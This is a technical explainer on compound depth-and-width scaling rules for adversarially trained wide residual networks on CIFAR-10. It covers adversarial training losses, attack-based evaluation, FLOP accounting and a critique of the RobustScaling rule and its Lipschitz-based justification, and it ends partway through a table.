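# Compound scaling rules for adversarially robust residual networks

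## Adversarial training, residual networks and compute budgets

A compound scaling rule specifies how to enlarge a neural network in several dimensions at once. For a given compute budget, it fixes how much goes into depth (more layers) and how much into width (more channels per layer), so designers need not search for a good shape at every size. Such rules became common in image classification after 2019, when Google researchers used one to scale up the EfficientNet family and raise its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. There is less research on rules for networks trained to withstand adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered slightly to cause a mistake. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) proposed the best-known of these rules, RobustScaling. Anyone who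 wants to use such a rule needs to know how it differs from the rules for clean accuracy and whether its gains hold when the rival networks get the same budget.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation limit

If a classifier labels an image $x$ correctly, an adversarial example is a second image, $x+\delta$, that lies within a stated distance of $x$ and that the classifier gets wrong. Work on scaling rules mostly measures this distance with the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single value in the image. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes it as a budget per pixel, where the attacker may change every pixel but none by more than the limit.

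The limit, written $\varepsilon$, usually takes one of a few standard values. Colour intensities run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change each intensity by at most eight levels. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, set the limit at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (32-by-32-pixel images in 10 or 100 classes) and 4/255 for ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). Changes this small should not alter an image's true label.

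Adversarial perturbations can be small and still ruin an ordinary network's accuracy. In *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019), a wide residual network trained in the usual way on CIFAR-10 reached 95.01% accuracy on clean images, but 0.00% under a 20-step attack at the standard perturbation limit.

### Adversarial training

The defence that has lasted is to train on attacked images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

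$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, $y$ is the correct label and $L$ is the loss, usually cross-entropy. The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed image instead of the clean one.

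Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training relies on an approximation. The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step of size $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss for each pixel. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and, after each, clips the result back inside the limit:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^{t}),y))\big)$$

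The symbol $\Pi_\varepsilon$ stands for the clipping and $\alpha$ for the step size. Two of the main studies of robust shapes are by Huang, Lu and colleagues and by Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), the latter titled *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*. Both train on CIFAR-10 with ten steps of 2/255 under a limit of 8/255. The steps add up to 20/255, which is enough to cross the permitted range from one side to the other.

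Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with seven PGD steps, and when Shafahi and colleagues re-tested it, it scored 87.25% on clean images and 45.84% under a 20-step attack. Adversarial training also seems to require more capacity, which is why researchers began studying the network's size and shape. A decision boundary has to be more complex to keep a whole box around each training image on the correct side than to separate the images alone. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD could end up predicting a single class for every input, even when the same networks learned the clean task well. To address this on CIFAR-10, they made the layers ten times wider.

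Two later variants change the loss but keep the min-max structure. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits robust error into ordinary error and the share of images that the network classifies correctly but that lie within $\varepsilon$ of its decision boundary. Its TRADES loss therefore combines a term for accuracy on the clean image with a consistency penalty on any gap between the predictions for the clean and perturbed images, and a weight $\lambda$ sets the balance. *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2020) introduces MART, which returns to training on the perturbed image and applies the consistency penalty mainly to images that the network misclassifies when clean.

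The table lists the three losses and the robust accuracy that Huang, Lu and colleagues measured when they trained the same network, WRN-28-10, with each. CE is cross-entropy, BCE is cross-entropy with an added margin term, KL measures the difference between two sets of predicted probabilities, $x'$ is the perturbed image and $p_y$ is the network's predicted probability for the correct class.

| Training method | Loss | 20-step PGD | 40-step CW |
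|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | CE(p(x′), y) | 52.44% | 50.97% |
| TRADES | CE(p(x), y) + λ·KL(p(x), p(x′)) | 55.90% | 53.15% |
| MART | BCE(p(x′), y) + λ·KL(p(x), p(x′))·(1 − p_y(x)) | 57.69% | 52.88% |

Changing only the loss changes accuracy under PGD by about five points. Gains from a better architecture are often smaller, so comparing two architectures is not very informative unless both were trained with the same method. The methods' ranking also depends on the attack, since MART leads under PGD but falls slightly behind TRADES under CW.

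### Attacks used for testing

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation limit. Ideally it would be the share classified correctly under every permitted perturbation, but that is intractable to compute. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that running an attack gives an upper bound on this ideal share, and that a poorly chosen attack gives a loose bound, which makes the network look more robust than it is.

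PGD with 20 steps is the usual quick test. The CW attack, named after Carlini and Wagner, replaces cross-entropy with a loss tied directly to the decision:

$$\mathrm{CW}(x,y) = -z_y + \max_{i\neq y} z_i$$

The $z_i$ are the class scores the network computes before turning them into probabilities. The loss is positive exactly when some wrong class outscores the right one. Carlini and Wagner built their original attacks to break a defence called defensive distillation, and succeeded on every image they tried. In the robustness literature, "CW" now usually means PGD steps on this loss.

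AutoAttack is a stricter standard than PGD. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found that PGD can fail because its fixed step size is badly chosen or because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero when a network is very confident. AutoAttack combines four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that start with a large step and halve it when progress stalls, one using cross-entropy and the other a margin loss that is unaffected by rescaling the class scores. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier attacks failed to fool. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published classifiers with the ensemble. It gave a lower robust accuracy than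 the original papers reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%.

The WRN-28-10 that Huang, Lu and colleagues trained with TRADES has a robust accuracy of 55.90% under 20-step PGD and 51.66% under AutoAttack, so results from the two attacks cannot be compared directly.

### Wide residual networks

A residual network is a stack of blocks, each of which adds a correction to its input: $x_{l+1} = x_l + F(x_l)$. In the basic block, $F$ consists of two 3×3 convolutions, layers that slide a small filter over the image. Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016) argued in *Wide Residual Networks* that residual networks had become too thin and too deep. Their 16-layer wide network matched the accuracy of a 1,000-layer thin one with a comparable number of parameters and trained several times faster. This result was about clean accuracy, but robustness researchers adopted the design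 and largely kept it.

For CIFAR images, the network has a single convolution followed by three stages, each a group of consecutive blocks that work at the same spatial resolution. The stages have base channel counts of 16, 32 and 64, all multiplied by a widening factor $W$. The first stage works on 32×32 feature maps. The first block of each later stage halves the height and width, so the second stage works on 16×16 maps and the third on 8×8 maps. Average pooling and a linear classifier follow the third stage.

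In the name WRN-$d$-$w$, $d$ is the number of convolutional layers and $w$ is the widening factor. The network has three stages of $D$ blocks, and each block has two convolutions, so the blocks contribute $6D$ layers. The other four layers are the opening convolution and a 1×1 convolution at the start of each stage that adjusts the number of channels on the shortcut. The total is therefore $d = 6D + 4$, a formula also given in *The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion* (2019). WRN-28-10 has four blocks per stage and 160, 320 and 640 channels. WRN-34-10 has five blocks per stage, and WRN-70-16, the largest of the family in most robustness papers, has eleven.

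Studies of scaling count depth in blocks, so WRN-28-10 has a total depth of 12 despite the 28 in its name. They also let the stages differ, and write $D_1, D_2, D_3$ for the depths and $W_1, W_2, W_3$ for the widening factors. The standard networks are the special case in which all stages have the same depth and the same widening factor.

### What a block costs

Consider a 3×3 convolution with $c$ channels coming in and $c$ going out. Each output channel needs a filter with nine weights for every input channel, so the layer has $9c^2$ weights. It applies all of them at each of the $s^2$ positions of an $s$-by-$s$ map, which takes $9c^2s^2$ multiply-adds. A basic block has two such layers:

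$$\text{parameters} \approx 18c^2, \qquad \text{FLOPs} \approx 18c^2s^2$$

FLOPs here means the number of arithmetic operations in one forward pass on one image, counting a multiply-add as one operation, as these papers usually do. Normalisation layers and shortcuts add very little.

Parameter count and compute both grow linearly with the number of blocks and with the square of the widening factor. The parameter counts that Zagoruyko and Komodakis list are consistent with this. WRN-16-10, WRN-22-10 and WRN-28-10 have 17.1, 26.8 and 36.5 million parameters, so adding one block to each stage adds 9.7 million. The formula gives $18(160^2+320^2+640^2)$, or 9.68 million. Doubling the widening factor of a 40-layer network from 4 to 8 increases its parameters from 8.9 to 35.7 million, a factor of four. For the same parameter count and compute, a network with half the channels can therefore have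 four times the blocks, and one with about 30% fewer channels can have twice as many. Every compound scaling rule for these networks sets how much width to trade for depth.

From one stage of a network to the next, the number of channels $c$ doubles and the side $s$ of the feature map halves. So $c^2$ quadruples, $s^2$ falls to a quarter, and the FLOPs of a block stay the same. An ordinary block in WRN-28-10 takes about 472 million FLOPs in any stage, but its parameters grow from 0.46 million in the first stage to 1.84 million in the second and 7.37 million in the third. The totals below account for the first block of each stage, which receives fewer channels than the others.

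| Stage of WRN-28-10 | Channels | Map | Parameters | Share | FLOPs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 32×32 | 1.6M | 4% | 1.68G | 32% |
| 2 | 320 | 16×16 | 7.0M | 19% | 1.78G | 34% |
| 3 | 640 | 8×8 | 27.9M | 76% | 1.78G | 34% |
| All | | | 36.5M | | 5.24G | |

Huang, Lu and colleagues report 36.5 million parameters and 5.20 billion FLOPs for the same network, so the estimate is close. The FLOPs are split almost evenly across the three stages, but the last stage contains about three-quarters of the parameters.

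A comparison at a matched budget has to state whether it matches FLOPs or parameters, because networks equal in one can differ widely in the other. Moving two blocks of WRN-28-10 from the third stage to the first leaves the FLOPs unchanged but cuts the parameter count from 36.5 to about 22.7 million. Exchanging one third-stage block for sixteen first-stage blocks keeps the parameter count the same but raises the compute for a forward pass from 5.2 to about 12.3 billion FLOPs. WRN-34-R, a reshaped network from Huang, Wang and colleagues, resembles the second case. It has 68.1 million parameters against 66.5 million for the standard WRN-34-12, but needs 19.1 billion FLOPs against 9.6 billion.

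Neither count measures running time. Graphics processors handle a few large operations better than a long chain of small ones, which Zagoruyko and Komodakis gave as an argument for wider networks. A deep, narrow network may well run more slowly than a wide, shallow one with equal FLOPs.

### Why the budget matters more under attack

Each PGD step needs a complete forward and backward pass through the network, about as much work as an ordinary training update. Training with $K$ steps therefore takes roughly $K+1$ times as much computation as standard training. For example, a hundred passes over the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 normally require 5 million forward-and-backward computations, but 55 million with the usual ten PGD steps. Measured training times are slightly lower than this formula predicts. Shafahi and colleagues report 5,418 minutes for a wide residual network trained with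 seven steps and 780 minutes for ordinary training, a ratio of about seven instead of the predicted eight.

Some adversarial training methods need less compute. Shafahi and colleagues reuse one backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation, which they call "free" adversarial training, and *Defense That Attacks* (2025) still trains its robust models that way. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, use a single FGSM step from a random starting point, which takes about as much compute as two ordinary passes over the data. On CIFAR-10, their network reached 46.06% robust accuracy under PGD after 12 minutes of training, while seven-step PGD training with the same engineering shortcuts reached 50.69% after 69 minutes. With a step size of 16/255, the one-step network kept 86.05% clean accuracy but its robust accuracy fell to 0.00%, a failure that Wong and colleagues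 call catastrophic overfitting.

The main CIFAR studies of network shape use ten attack steps per training update and train many networks. Huang, Lu and colleagues adversarially trained and evaluated more than 1,200. Any FLOP saved in the forward pass is saved again at every attack step, so a shape that reaches the same robust accuracy at half the FLOPs saves about eleven times as much computation as it would in standard training. The amount of computation required probably also explains why so much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10. Shafahi and colleagues reported in 2019 that only laboratories with hundreds of graphics processors had been able to do adversarial training on ImageNet.

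## Grid experiments that scaled depth and width separately

In 2021 Huang, Wang and colleagues separately varied the depth and width of the stages in WRN-34-10, a network already tested extensively in defence papers. Shrinking the last stage made it more robust. When they combined their best depths with their best widths, no combination beat the simplest change they had already found. This is the main published evidence against a joint rule, so it matters how they chose the combinations.

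In these experiments, d5-5-5 means five blocks in each of the three stages, and w10-10-10 means a widening factor of 10 in each stage. The standard WRN-34-10 uses both settings.

### The depth grid

Each stage could have 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks, which gives 125 settings. Huang, Wang and colleagues kept the widening factor at 10 and trained all 125 networks on CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training, then attacked each with 20-step PGD. The table lists the five most robust networks and the uniform baseline, which came 45th. The FLOPs are estimates from the block costs given earlier.

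| Blocks per stage | Parameters | FLOPs (est.) | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d9-7-1 | 22.19M | 7.6G | 86.84% | 54.03% |
| d9-9-1 | 25.88M | 8.5G | 86.90% | 53.65% |
| d7-9-3 | 39.71M | 8.5G | 86.91% | 53.16% |
| d7-7-1 | 21.27M | 6.7G | 87.01% | 52.97% |
| d7-5-1 | 17.58M | 5.7G | 86.82% | 52.93% |
| d5-5-5 | 46.16M | 6.7G | 87.06% | 51.43% |

All five have a short last stage and at least five blocks in each of the other two. Every network marked at 50% or below in the published plot has only one block in the first or second stage. Parameter count is a poor guide to robustness here. Some networks with over 80 million parameters did worse than some with 20 million, and networks with about 20 million differed by up to roughly six points.

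That six-point spread overstates the effect of shape, because the compute was not matched. By the block formula, d1-1-3 has the same number of parameters as d9-7-1, since two third-stage blocks hold as many weights as eight first-stage and six second-stage blocks. But d1-1-3, one of the networks at or below 50%, needs about 1.9 billion FLOPs, while d9-7-1 needs 7.6 billion. A fairer comparison is d7-7-1 against d5-5-5. Both have 15 blocks and need the same number of FLOPs, and d7-7-1 is 1.5 points more robust with less than half the parameters.

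Noise is another reason for caution. The published tables give one figure per network and list the same baseline twice, at 51.43% and 52.04%. Huang, Lu and colleagues trained several standard wide networks three times each with the same loss and found standard deviations of up to 0.4 points. If all 125 networks were equally robust, noise of that size would still put the best about one point above the average. The 2.6-point lead of d9-7-1 is too large to be noise alone, but the order within the top five means little.

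Huang, Wang and colleagues then varied the number of blocks in one stage at a time, holding the other two stages at five. Removing blocks from the first or second stage lowered robustness, and removing them from the last stage raised it. They suggest that adversarial training needs capacity in the early layers to fit the perturbed images, but the grid does not test this conjecture.

### Narrowing one stage at a time

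For width there was no full grid. Having seen the depth results, Huang, Wang and colleagues set one stage's widening factor to 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 and left the other two at 10, with five blocks in every stage. Narrowing the first or second stage hurt robustness down to a factor of 4, after which a further cut to 2 made little difference. Narrowing the last stage helped:

| Widening factors | Parameters | FLOPs (est.) | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD |
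|---|---|---|---|---|
| w10-10-10 | 46.16M | 6.7G | 87.13% | 52.04% |
| w10-10-8 | 33.80M | 5.9G | 87.17% | 52.62% |
| w10-10-6 | 24.10M | 5.2G | 86.80% | 53.57% |
| w10-10-4 | 17.05M | 4.8G | 87.03% | 54.28% |
| w10-10-2 | 12.66M | 4.5G | 86.79% | 53.95% |

The best setting, w10-10-4, gives the last stage 256 channels, fewer than the 320 of the stage before it, whereas standard wide networks double their channels at every stage. It also seems preferable to the winner of the depth grid, with similar robustness, 5 million fewer parameters and about 37% less compute. The small drop in robustness from w10-10-4 to w10-10-2 is within noise, so the experiment only roughly locates the best widening factor for the last stage. It did not test factors above 10 in any stage.

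### The combinations that failed

The next step was to shrink the last stage in both depth and width, but this soon stopped improving results. Removing the last stage (d5-5-0) lowered the score to two points below the baseline. A network with d5-5-1 and w10-10-2 scored about 52%, no better than the baseline, but had 70% fewer parameters.

Huang, Wang and colleagues then combined each of the five depth settings at the top of the grid with each of the five width settings in the table above. None of the 25 combinations beat w10-10-4 with its original five blocks per stage. The combinations reached about the same 54% but needed more compute, so the researchers stopped looking for a joint rule.

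The paper reports that one combination, d7-9-3 with w10-10-4, uses two times more FLOPs than WRN-34-10. The block formula gives about 7.5 billion FLOPs for the combination and 6.7 billion for WRN-34-10, a ratio of 1.1. The ratio is about 1.6 against w10-10-4 at its original depth, and all 25 combinations use more FLOPs than that network. The conclusion that the combinations were a worse use of compute therefore holds, but they needed less extra compute than the paper reports.

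These results are weaker evidence about joint rules in general than they first seem. All five depth settings had a short last stage, and four of the five width settings narrowed that same stage, so most of the combinations cut it twice, once in depth and once in width. The results show that the two cuts are substitutes. Once one has removed the excess capacity, the other can add little and may remove capacity that the network needs.

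The 25 combinations covered little of the trade-off between depth and width that a compound rule sets, because the first two stages always had a widening factor of 10. The depth share, which is the total number of blocks divided by the sum of the blocks and the widening factors, ranged only from 0.30 to 0.46 across the combinations, compared with 0.33 for WRN-34-10. Huang, Lu and colleagues later held FLOPs fixed, varied the depth share from 0.3 to nearly 0.95, and found the best robustness near 0.7.

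The combinations also differed in compute, from an estimated 5.4 to 8.5 billion FLOPs, and differences of half a point between them would be hard to tell from noise. Huang, Wang and colleagues acknowledged that a finer search over widths might find something better. Their result is good evidence that the benefits of separately chosen depths and widths do not simply add up, but weak evidence that no joint rule exists.

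### A single multiplier instead

Huang, Wang and colleagues kept five blocks per stage and multiplied all three width factors of w10-10-4 by the same number, γ, instead of using a joint rule. The FLOPs below are again estimates, except the last figure, which Huang, Lu and colleagues report.

| γ | Widening factors | Parameters | FLOPs | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.5-2.5-1 | 1.07M | 0.3G | 80.61% | 50.90% |
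| 0.5 | 5-5-2 | 4.27M | 1.2G | 84.31% | 54.07% |
| 1.0 | 10-10-4 | 17.05M | 4.8G | 87.00% | 54.99% |
| 1.5 | 15-15-6 | 38.33M | 10.8G | 87.68% | 55.33% |
| 2.0 | 20-20-8 | 68.12M | 19.1G | 88.12% | 55.35% |

In this table, the network at γ = 0.5 has less than a tenth of the parameters of WRN-34-10 but is at least two points more robust. Returns diminish quickly as γ increases. Going from γ = 1 to γ = 2 quadruples parameters and compute but adds 0.36 points of robustness, about half the gap between the two published figures for w10-10-4 (54.28% and 54.99%). Robustness is flat above γ = 1.5, although clean accuracy still rises.

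The largest network is WRN-34-R, the earlier example of a match in parameters but not in FLOPs. Its 55.35% comes from the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under PGD. By the end of training, that figure had fallen to 51.08%.

The multiplier γ changes only width, so it is not a compound rule. Increasing it moves networks away from the deep, narrow shapes that later did well, and the depth share falls from 0.71 at γ = 0.25 to 0.24 at γ = 2. The flattening may mean that this family has reached its limit on CIFAR-10, or that the extra compute should have gone into depth. The results in the table are consistent with both explanations.

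The same proportions also improve robustness in other architectures, but by less. Huang, Wang and colleagues cut the last stage of VGG-11, an older network without residual connections, from 512 to 205 channels. Its best AutoAttack accuracy rose from 39.84% to 40.65%, while its parameter count fell from 9.2 to 5.8 million. DenseNet-121 gained only 0.2 points. They also report a gain for a network found by automated search, but several of its figures are identical to those for DenseNet-121, which looks like a copying error. On ImageNet, narrowing the last stage of a ResNet-50 and scaling the network back up to its original parameter count raised its accuracy under ten-step PGD from 30.48% to 31.14%.

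### The Lipschitz explanation

Why should a smaller last stage help? Huang, Wang and colleagues answer in terms of the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in a network's output and the change in the input that causes it:

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\| \le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

A small constant means that small perturbations cannot move the output far. For a plain network with ReLU activations, $L$ is at most the product of the layers' spectral norms, where a layer's spectral norm is the most it can stretch any input. If a layer's weights are independent Gaussian values with standard deviation $\sigma_j$, random matrix theory bounds the expected norm, and multiplying over $n$ layers of widths $h_j$ gives

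$$L \le \prod_{j=1}^{n}\big(\sqrt{h_{j-1}}+\sqrt{h_j}\big)\,\sigma_j$$

The version for convolutions also includes the side $m_j$ of the feature map, the kernel size $k_j$ and the channel count $W_j$:

$$L \le \prod_{j=1}^{n}\big(m_j\sqrt{W_{j-1}}+(m_j-k_j+1)\sqrt{W_j}\big)\,\sigma_j$$

Both bounds grow with width, and exponentially with depth. Huang, Wang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training needs a large network, but that a larger network is also less stable, and that reducing capacity in the last stage helps most.

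They backed this with two measurements on the CIFAR-10 test set. The empirical Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to perturbation size that PGD can find for each image, averaged over images. Perturbation stability is the share of images whose predicted class the attack cannot change, whether or not that class is correct. The second measure comes from *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which points out that an image counts towards robust accuracy exactly when the network classifies it correctly and its prediction is stable.

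Reducing either the depth or the width of the last stage lowered the measured constant and raised stability. Clean accuracy stayed within about 0.4 points across the width settings, so nearly all the gain in robustness must have come from stability. This follows partly from the definition of robust accuracy, which combines only clean accuracy and stability, and it doesn't explain why stability improved.

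### Where the explanation fails

The convolutional bound is hard to reconcile with the grid results it is meant to explain. For an ordinary 3×3 layer in WRN-34-10, the formula gives a factor of about 784σ in the first stage, 537σ in the second and 354σ in the third, because the feature maps shrink faster than the square root of the channel count grows. Moving blocks from the last stage to the first should therefore raise the bound, unless training leaves much smaller weights in the early layers. Yet d7-7-1 and d9-7-1, which have more blocks in the first stage and fewer in the last, are more robust than d5-5-5.

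It also points the wrong way on deep, narrow networks. Suppose each of $n$ layers contributes a factor $a$, so that the bound is $a^n$. Halving the channels divides each factor by $\sqrt{2}$ and, at the same FLOPs, pays for four times as many layers. The new bound is

$$\left(\frac{a}{\sqrt{2}}\right)^{4n}=\left(\frac{a^4}{4}\right)^{n}$$

which is larger than $a^n$ whenever $a$ exceeds about 1.6. A fully connected layer with a common random initialisation, $\sigma=\sqrt{2/h}$, has a factor of $2\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.8. On this reasoning the deep, narrow network should be much the less robust of the two, whereas Huang, Lu and colleagues found the opposite at equal FLOPs, up to a point. With that initialisation the factor does not depend on width at all, so narrowing a layer would not even lower the bound.

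One problem is that the bound is very loose. The theorem about random matrices assumes independent entries, but the matrix of a convolution is mostly zeros and repeats the same few weights at every position. Other theory gives much milder growth with depth. *Robustness in deep learning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) compares three bounds for fully connected networks of width $m$ and depth $L$. The bound of Huang, Wang and colleagues grows as $2^{(3L-5)/2}\sqrt{m}$ and that of Wu and colleagues roughly as $\sqrt{mL}$. Going from 28 to 34 layers multiplies the first by 512 and the second by 1.1. In the bound that Zhu and colleagues prove, the effect of width fades once the network is wide enough, and depth can help or hurt depending on how the weights are initialised. Their analysis removes any general theoretical reason to expect depth to be harmful, but it does not predict which shape is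 more robust under PGD, because it covers average sensitivity to random perturbations in networks whose weights barely move during training.

The measurements also fit the theory only partly. Narrowing the first stage to a factor of 4 lowered the measured Lipschitz constant inside that stage but not for the whole network. Narrowing the second stage lowered it for the whole network but did not improve clean accuracy, stability or robustness. Huang, Wang and colleagues found that cutting depth or width in either early stage reduced both clean accuracy and stability. A lower Lipschitz constant is therefore not enough for robustness. One reason may be that the constant does not account for the margin between classes. Doubling every class score doubles the constant without changing any prediction.

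Huang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem leaves out interactions between non-adjacent layers. They suggest the last stage matters most because it is closest to the output, and note that in WRN-34-R the narrow last stage offsets the higher constants of the widened early stages. This account describes their measurements but gives no formula for how much width to trade for depth.

Wu and colleagues instead attribute the wide network's problem to its training. They write the adversarial loss as the clean loss plus λ times the extra loss that the attack causes, so λ = 1 is standard adversarial training. At the same λ, wider networks were less stable, and the best λ rose with width. Increasing λ from 1 to 2 raised the uniform WRN-34-10's robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 50.12% to 55.78%, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Wu and colleagues used a larger attack step than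 Huang, Wang and colleagues, so the scores are not directly comparable, but the gain of 5.7 points is more than twice what reshaping the last stage achieved.

A narrow last stage may therefore have some of the same effect as stronger regularisation. Huang, Wang and colleagues take a similar view, describing reshaping as an alternative way to offset the instability of wide networks. Their grid used one training recipe throughout, so some of the advantage of d9-7-1 and w10-10-4 could disappear if the uniform network were trained with a λ suited to its width. Testing that would require tuning λ separately for each shape.

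## A sweep at fixed FLOPs: how the RobustScaling rule was fitted

Huang, Lu and colleagues thought the failed combinations of 2021 left open whether a joint rule exists. They released their study as a preprint in 2022 and published it at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2023. They repeated the grid experiments on a larger scale and added a test that Huang, Wang and colleagues had not run, trading width for depth at fixed FLOPs. The best networks had about seven blocks for every three units of widening factor. The RobustScaling rule combines this ratio with fixed proportions between the stages.

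### Two larger grids

In the depth grid, each of the three stages could have 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 9 or 11 blocks, which gives 343 networks with 16 to 70 layers. In the width grid, each stage's widening factor could be 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 16 or 20, which gives 512 networks. The researchers trained all 855 networks on CIFAR-10, using TRADES as the default loss, and compared them by accuracy under the 40-step CW attack.

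Huang, Lu and colleagues report "no substantial correlations" between a network's total depth or width and its robustness. This is a fair description of the width grid but not of the depth grid. The plots in the conference version give rank correlations (Kendall's τ) of 0.220 for width and 0.561 for depth. Ignoring ties, the deeper network was more robust in about 78% of pairs, and the wider network in about 61%. Width correlated less strongly with robustness even though the width grid covers a 25-fold range of compute and the depth grid only about a 5.5-fold range.

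Networks of the same total size still differed widely, so the next step was to find out how the best ones divided their blocks and channels. At each total depth, the researchers ranked the networks by robustness and looked at the share of blocks in each stage. The top networks split most of their blocks evenly between the first two stages and had a short last stage, while the bottom networks had a long last stage. The best networks in the width grid had a small widening factor in the last stage and the largest one in the second. Averaging over the top-ranked networks at all sizes gave two sets of proportions:

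$$D_1:D_2:D_3 = 2:2:1, \qquad W_1:W_2:W_3 = 2:2.5:1$$

Both are consistent with the 2021 finding that the last stage should be small. Comparing networks of equal total depth is fair because a block takes the same FLOPs in any stage. The width comparison is slightly less fair because compute grows with the square of the widening factor. A 2:2.5:1 network takes about 12% more FLOPs than a uniform one with the same total widening factor.

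A larger concern is that the final rule applies these proportions outside the range of the grids. No stage in the depth grid had more than 11 blocks, but the first two stages of every network the rule later produced have at least 14 each. The smallest of those networks also has a widening factor of 3 in its last stage, below the width grid's minimum of 4. The 2:2:1 and 2:2.5:1 splits may well hold for these deeper and narrower shapes, but the grids did not compare them with other splits at those depths and widths.

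### Sweeping the depth share

With the proportions between stages fixed, the only remaining choice at a given number of FLOPs is how to divide them between depth and width. Huang, Lu and colleagues describe this split with the depth share, $r_D$, the number of blocks as a fraction of the number of blocks plus the widening factors. They varied the share from 0.3 to just under 0.95 at two fixed totals, 5 billion and 20 billion FLOPs. The table gives the approximate shapes at 5 billion FLOPs, calculated from the stage proportions and the FLOPs a basic block uses.

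| Depth share | Total blocks | Total widening factor | Layers | Channels per stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 11 | 26 | 26 | 151-377-301 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 43 | 114-284-227 |
| 0.7 | 34 | 15 | 73 | 86-214-171 |
| 0.9 | 85 | 9 | 173 | 55-137-109 |

Standard wide networks are near the top of this table. WRN-28-10 has a depth share of 0.29 and WRN-70-16 has one of 0.41.

At both budgets, robustness rose steadily with the depth share, peaked at a share of about 0.7, and then deteriorated rapidly, according to the researchers. The drop looks steeper than it is, partly because of how the share is defined. The ratio of blocks to widening factor is $r_D/(1-r_D)$, which rises from 1 to 2.3 as the share goes from 0.5 to 0.7, but from 2.3 to 9 as it goes from 0.7 to 0.9. Equal steps in the share therefore change the network's shape much more when the share is high. At a share of 0.95, a network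 with 5 billion FLOPs would have about 280 layers, and some of the decline may occur because such a network is hard to train with settings chosen for ordinary ones.

The effect is moderate. The published plots show fitted curves with 95% confidence intervals, and their vertical axes span about three points of accuracy at 5 billion FLOPs and two at 20 billion. Repeated training runs of the standard networks had standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.3 points under the same attack. Because a smooth curve is nearly flat around its maximum, noise of this size makes the exact peak hard to locate. The sweep is good evidence that 0.7 beats 0.3 and 0.9, but it probably can't show whether 0.7 is better than 0.65 or 0.75.

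Huang, Lu and colleagues also tested the stage proportions without changing the depth share. One set of networks kept the standard widths and total depth but divided the blocks 2:2:1, for example 5-5-2 instead of 4-4-4. Another set kept the standard depths but divided the widening factors 2:2.5:1, for example 11-13-6 instead of 10-10-10. According to their supplement, the joint rule beat the first set by about two points and the second by about one at a small budget. Neither set combined the two splits, so this comparison alone cannot show that the depth share matters. The evidence for that comes from the sweep, where the networks near 0.3 have both splits and roughly the depth share of a standard network.

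### The rule as an algorithm

RobustScaling turns a FLOP target into a network in four steps.

1. Choose the target, $F$.
2. Write the depths as $2k, 2k, k$ and the widening factors as $2m, 2.5m, m$.
3. Set the depth share to 0.7. This means $5k/(5k+5.5m)=0.7$, so $k \approx 2.57m$.
4. Increase $m$ until the network costs about $F$, then round the depths and widening factors to whole numbers.

For networks with basic blocks, the fourth step does not need a search. A block with widening factor $W$ takes about $18\cdot16^2\cdot32^2\,W^2$, or 4.72 million times $W^2$, FLOPs in every stage. Adding up the stages gives

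$$F \approx 4.72\times10^{6}\,\big(D_1W_1^2+D_2W_2^2+D_3W_3^2\big) \approx 2.6\times10^{8}\,m^3$$

With $F$ in billions, $m$ is therefore about $1.57\,F^{1/3}$. For a target of 5 billion FLOPs, $m=2.68$ and $k=6.87$, which gives depths of 13.7, 13.7 and 6.9 and widening factors of 5.4, 6.7 and 2.7. These round to 14-14-7 and 5-7-3, the published settings of WRN-A1, the smallest network in the family. WRN-A1 has 35 blocks and its widening factors sum to 15, so its depth share is 35/50, or exactly 0.7.

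### WRN-A1 by hand

Multiplying the widening factors by the base channel counts of 16, 32 and 64 gives 80, 224 and 192 channels. In the first stage, an ordinary block has $18\times80^2$, or 115,200, weights and applies them at 1,024 positions, which takes 118 million FLOPs. Fourteen such blocks take 1.65 billion. The totals below differ slightly because they account for the first block of each stage.

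| Stage | Blocks | Channels | Map | Parameters | FLOPs | Share of FLOPs |
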